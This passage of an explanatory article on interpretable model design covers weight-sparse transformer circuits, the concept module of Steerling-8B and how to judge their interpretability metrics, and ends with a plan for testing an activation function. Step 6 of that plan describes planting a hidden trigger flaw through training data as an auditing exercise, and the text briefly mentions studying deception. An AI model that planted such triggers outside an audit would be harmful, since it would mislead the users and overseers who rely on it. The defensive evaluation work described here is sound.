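and looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token. Their main measure of a circuit's size is its number of edges, the nonzero weights that connect its nodes.

Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on the training data. Switching off only a circuit's nodes severely harmed performance on its task, so the model relies on them. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects that a string has opened, and another is positive for a double quotation mark and negative for a single one. An attention head then uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

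### The cost of sparse weights

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of the difference comes from hardware, because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights prevent this. On an H100 processor, the units that multiply such blocks are about 16 times faster than all the others combined. Gao and colleagues conclude that training a sparse frontier model this way is infeasible.

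Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved its loss and its circuits. But the researchers struggled to keep circuits small in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, which Barez and colleagues still describe as a challenge.

### Can circuit size mislead?

A designer could reduce the number of edges in a circuit without making the model much easier to understand. Suppose a circuit has 20 neurons that each read from the same 20 coordinates. In a dense model, it has 400 edges. If only one in 16 of those weights is nonzero, it has 25 edges, but someone still has to interpret the same 40 nodes. Having fewer edges does make a circuit easier to follow, and pruning a sparse model may remove nodes too. However, weight sparsity directly lowers the number of edges, so a comparison should also count nodes.

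Edges also don't show how much information each node carries. In the circuit that counts nested brackets, the size of one coordinate represents the depth, so a reader has to understand several levels of activation. Gao and colleagues tested how much such levels matter by restricting every node in a circuit to two values. The results were noisy, but models with more nonzero weights generally tolerated this restriction better, while models with fewer had smaller circuits. A designer who considered only circuit size would therefore tend to choose models whose activations are harder to describe as on or off.

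A circuit's size also depends on how researchers search for it. Gao and colleagues found much smaller circuits with trained switches than with a method that ranked nodes by their estimated effect on the loss. They retuned the search for every model and task, which makes their comparison fairer. For the bracket circuit, they also removed some components by hand and rescaled others to compensate. They checked that the removed components were redundant, but warn that free use of rescaling can hide superposition. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) examines this kind of problem and treats the level of sparsity as another factor that can change a conclusion.

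Small circuits can also share polysemantic nodes. If a hundred tasks each use the same ten nodes, each node could have up to a hundred roles. Some nodes in the quotation-mark circuit had a single meaning across all the training data, but others didn't. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looked for meanings that hold beyond one task and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. This is better evidence that a model is readable in general than a set of small circuits is. The result may depend on training with sparse weights from the start, since *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a vision transformer made its weights, but not its computation, more modular.

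The most convincing result in Gao and colleagues' study doesn't depend on circuit size. They found that the bracket circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text, and predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. Both the complete model and dense models of similar ability made this mistake. But the researchers studied only three circuits this closely, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

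### Concepts built into the model

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at the company Guide Labs tried to make a model use concepts named in advance. They first used language models to build a library of more than 33,000 concepts and label the training text with them. To check 34 of the concepts, people rated how well different names fitted each concept's characteristic words. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

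Their concept module sits between the transformer's last layer and its output. It splits the final vector h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts, and u is a similar sum for about 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model learns for itself. The residual ε is whatever is left. Because the output layer is linear, the score for a token y (its logit, before conversion to a probability) splits in the same way:

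score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y is the output layer's vector for that token. A user can therefore calculate how much each concept raised or lowered the score.

The split is exact for any concepts, even random directions, because ε makes up the difference. The module becomes informative only if training makes the concepts meaningful and makes them carry most of the information the model uses. Three extra losses encourage this. One trains the module to predict the concept labels, one trains u to cover what the named concepts leave out, and one penalizes overlap between the information in k and u. The researchers also randomly dropped parts of ε during training so that the model would rely on it less.

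They compared autoregressive models, which write one token at a time, and diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens, each with and without the module. The amount of training compute varied by a factor of about 1,000. They then trained a diffusion model called Steerling-8B, with 8 billion parameters, on 1.2 trillion tokens, followed by a further 150 billion. They used four measures of interpretability:

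| Measure | What it tests | Trained directly? | After 1.2 trillion tokens | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | Does the module predict the right labels? | Yes | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | Do k and u carry separate information? | Yes | 1.907 | 1.546 |
| Concept contribution (0 to 1) | How much of the score comes from k and u? | Yes, through the loss for u | 0.851 | 0.876 |
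| Known concept alignment (1 to 5) | Does a concept's direction favour related words? | Not at first | 3.73 | 3.77 |

All four improved with compute in both kinds of model.

### Why an untrained measure is better evidence

The first three measures mainly show whether the training succeeded. If researchers add a loss to the objective and it falls, the model has done what they rewarded, but that may not help anyone understand it. Madsen and colleagues point out, for example, that removing ε would raise the contribution to 1.0 by construction. This would happen even if nobody could interpret the concepts.

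The values are also hard to judge without baselines. Most concepts are absent from any given passage, so a low concept loss is easy to reach. If each passage had ten of 33,000 concepts, a module that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 10/33,000 would have a loss of about 0.003. Contribution adds up absolute values, so it can understate the residual's effect. Suppose the named concepts contribute +10 to a token's score, the unnamed ones −8 and the residual +2. The contribution is 18/20, or 90%, although the residual supplies half of the final score of 4. The measure also counts unnamed concepts in full, although people would still have to interpret them.

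To measure known concept alignment, a language model judged how well each named concept's name matched the tokens whose scores its direction raised most. No loss required a match during the first stage of training, so alignment could have been poor even if training had succeeded. For example, the module could have predicted the label "baseball" perfectly while its direction raised the scores of unrelated words. The average of 3.73 is therefore evidence of a match that the researchers hadn't directly rewarded.

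The model learned to predict words and concept labels together, so this evidence isn't fully independent. If "baseball" is active in passages about baseball, ordinary training tends to make its direction favour baseball words. In the second stage, the researchers also added a loss that explicitly rewarded directions for making characteristic words more likely. The later score of 3.77 therefore reflects something close to direct training, and the earlier 3.73 is the more independent result.

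A causal test after the first stage was less encouraging. The researchers compared steering Steerling-8B towards a concept with naming the concept in a prompt. A judge rated 72 concepts from 0 to 2:

| Method | Concept present | Quality of text | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |

The model's good scores on the four measures didn't guarantee that people could control it. Steering produced more of the concept but worse text. It worked especially poorly for less common concepts, roughly a third of which never became active however strongly the researchers added their directions. Training the model to respond to steering, along with the other changes in the second stage, raised the harmonic mean to 1.148.

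The module's effect on performance is also uncertain. Madsen and colleagues conclude that it reduces performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models scale. But the module made up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model and only 4% in Steerling-8B. They acknowledge that this handicaps the smallest models and makes performance seem to improve faster with scale. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, scored between 48.2% and 67.3%. Those models also differ in data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the module's effect.

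Even a perfect module would explain only the last step. It could show that "baseball" raised the score for "pitcher", but not how the layers below detected "baseball". Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make every neuron or attention head understandable.

### Taking an ordinary model apart

A designer could instead choose the architecture for performance and focus on analysing the trained model. This works on existing models and adds no training compute. Researchers can also repeat the analysis when they have better tools, whereas changing a built-in concept library would require more training. The small neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B show that better tools can make an unchanged architecture look much more interpretable.

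This approach leaves designers no influence over how the model organises its computation. Madsen and colleagues argue that ordinary training rewards only prediction, so nothing ensures that the units an analyst recovers are ones the model uses. They cite a study by Korznikov and colleagues (not the Sparse Transformer study) in which random baselines matched trained SAEs on tests of concept detection and causal editing. Gao and colleagues add that circuits made from learned units may partly reflect the analyst's choice of units.

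These are reasons to test a decomposition, but they don't show that building concepts in is better. A built-in library also reflects its designers' choices, and whatever it leaves out ends up in unnamed concepts or the residual.

Gao and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches. They trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP block. They trained the pair to match the dense model's predictions even when part of the computation ran in the sparse model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These are only two hand-picked examples, but they suggest that a sparse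 model could help explain a dense one without replacing it. To save compute, Gao and colleagues propose limiting such a model to a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception.

### A plan for testing a new activation function

Suppose a designer invents an activation function, and 60% of the neurons in a model that uses it seem to respond to a single concept, judging by their top-activating examples, compared with 40% in an ordinary model. The following plan, which uses invented numbers, would test whether the new model is easier to understand.

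1. Train matched baselines. The designer trains an ordinary model with the same loss and another with the same number of neurons, using several sizes and at least three random seeds. Raters who don't know which model is which then score random neurons. About 770 from each model would give a margin of error of five points for the difference. This step would catch an advantage that comes from extra width, weaker performance or a lucky training run.

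2. Score random networks. The designer applies the same automated score to untrained versions of both models. Suppose the trained models score 0.80 and 0.70, and the untrained ones 0.75 and 0.65. The whole difference of 0.10 was there before training, so it isn't evidence that the new model learned cleaner concepts. Heap and colleagues' results with random transformers are the reason for this check.

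3. Score the full activation range. The test examples come equally from each tenth of the range, along with text that leaves the neuron inactive. The designer records activations at the point where the next matrix receives them, after any normalization. If the new function scores higher for the strongest tenth but lower for the weakest, it may have moved unrelated features into weak activations, as SoLU seems to have done.

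4. Measure the clean neurons' share of the computation. The designer scores every neuron in a layer, keeps only the clean ones and freezes the rest at their average activations. The share is

 (L_none − L_clean) / (L_none − L_full)

 where L_none is the loss with every neuron in the layer frozen, L_clean is the loss with only the clean ones working and L_full is the normal loss. With losses of 3.60, 3.42 and 3.00, the share is 0.18/0.60, or 30%. If a random set of the same number of neurons restores 55%, the mixed neurons are doing most of the work. This would catch a design that raises its score by adding clean neurons that the model hardly uses.

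5. Run a causal test. The designer chooses 20 tasks in advance and searches for circuits in both models, with the same method and the same amount of tuning, counting both nodes and edges. Analysts then predict what will happen when someone changes particular neurons or gives the model an unusual input, as Gao and colleagues did with long lists. This step would catch neurons whose descriptions don't predict their effects, and circuits that have fewer edges but are no easier to understand.

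6. Use a measure held back from selection. Before comparing any designs, a separate team prepares training data that gives both models the same hidden flaw, such as a wrong answer whenever a certain phrase appears. Once the designer has settled on a final version, analysts get a fixed number of hours to find the flaw in each model. Several flaws and several analysts would make the result less dependent on luck. If the new model does well in the first five steps but analysts find its flaws no more often, the designer may have optimised the earlier measures without making the model easier to understand. A designer who then changes the function needs new flaws for the next test.
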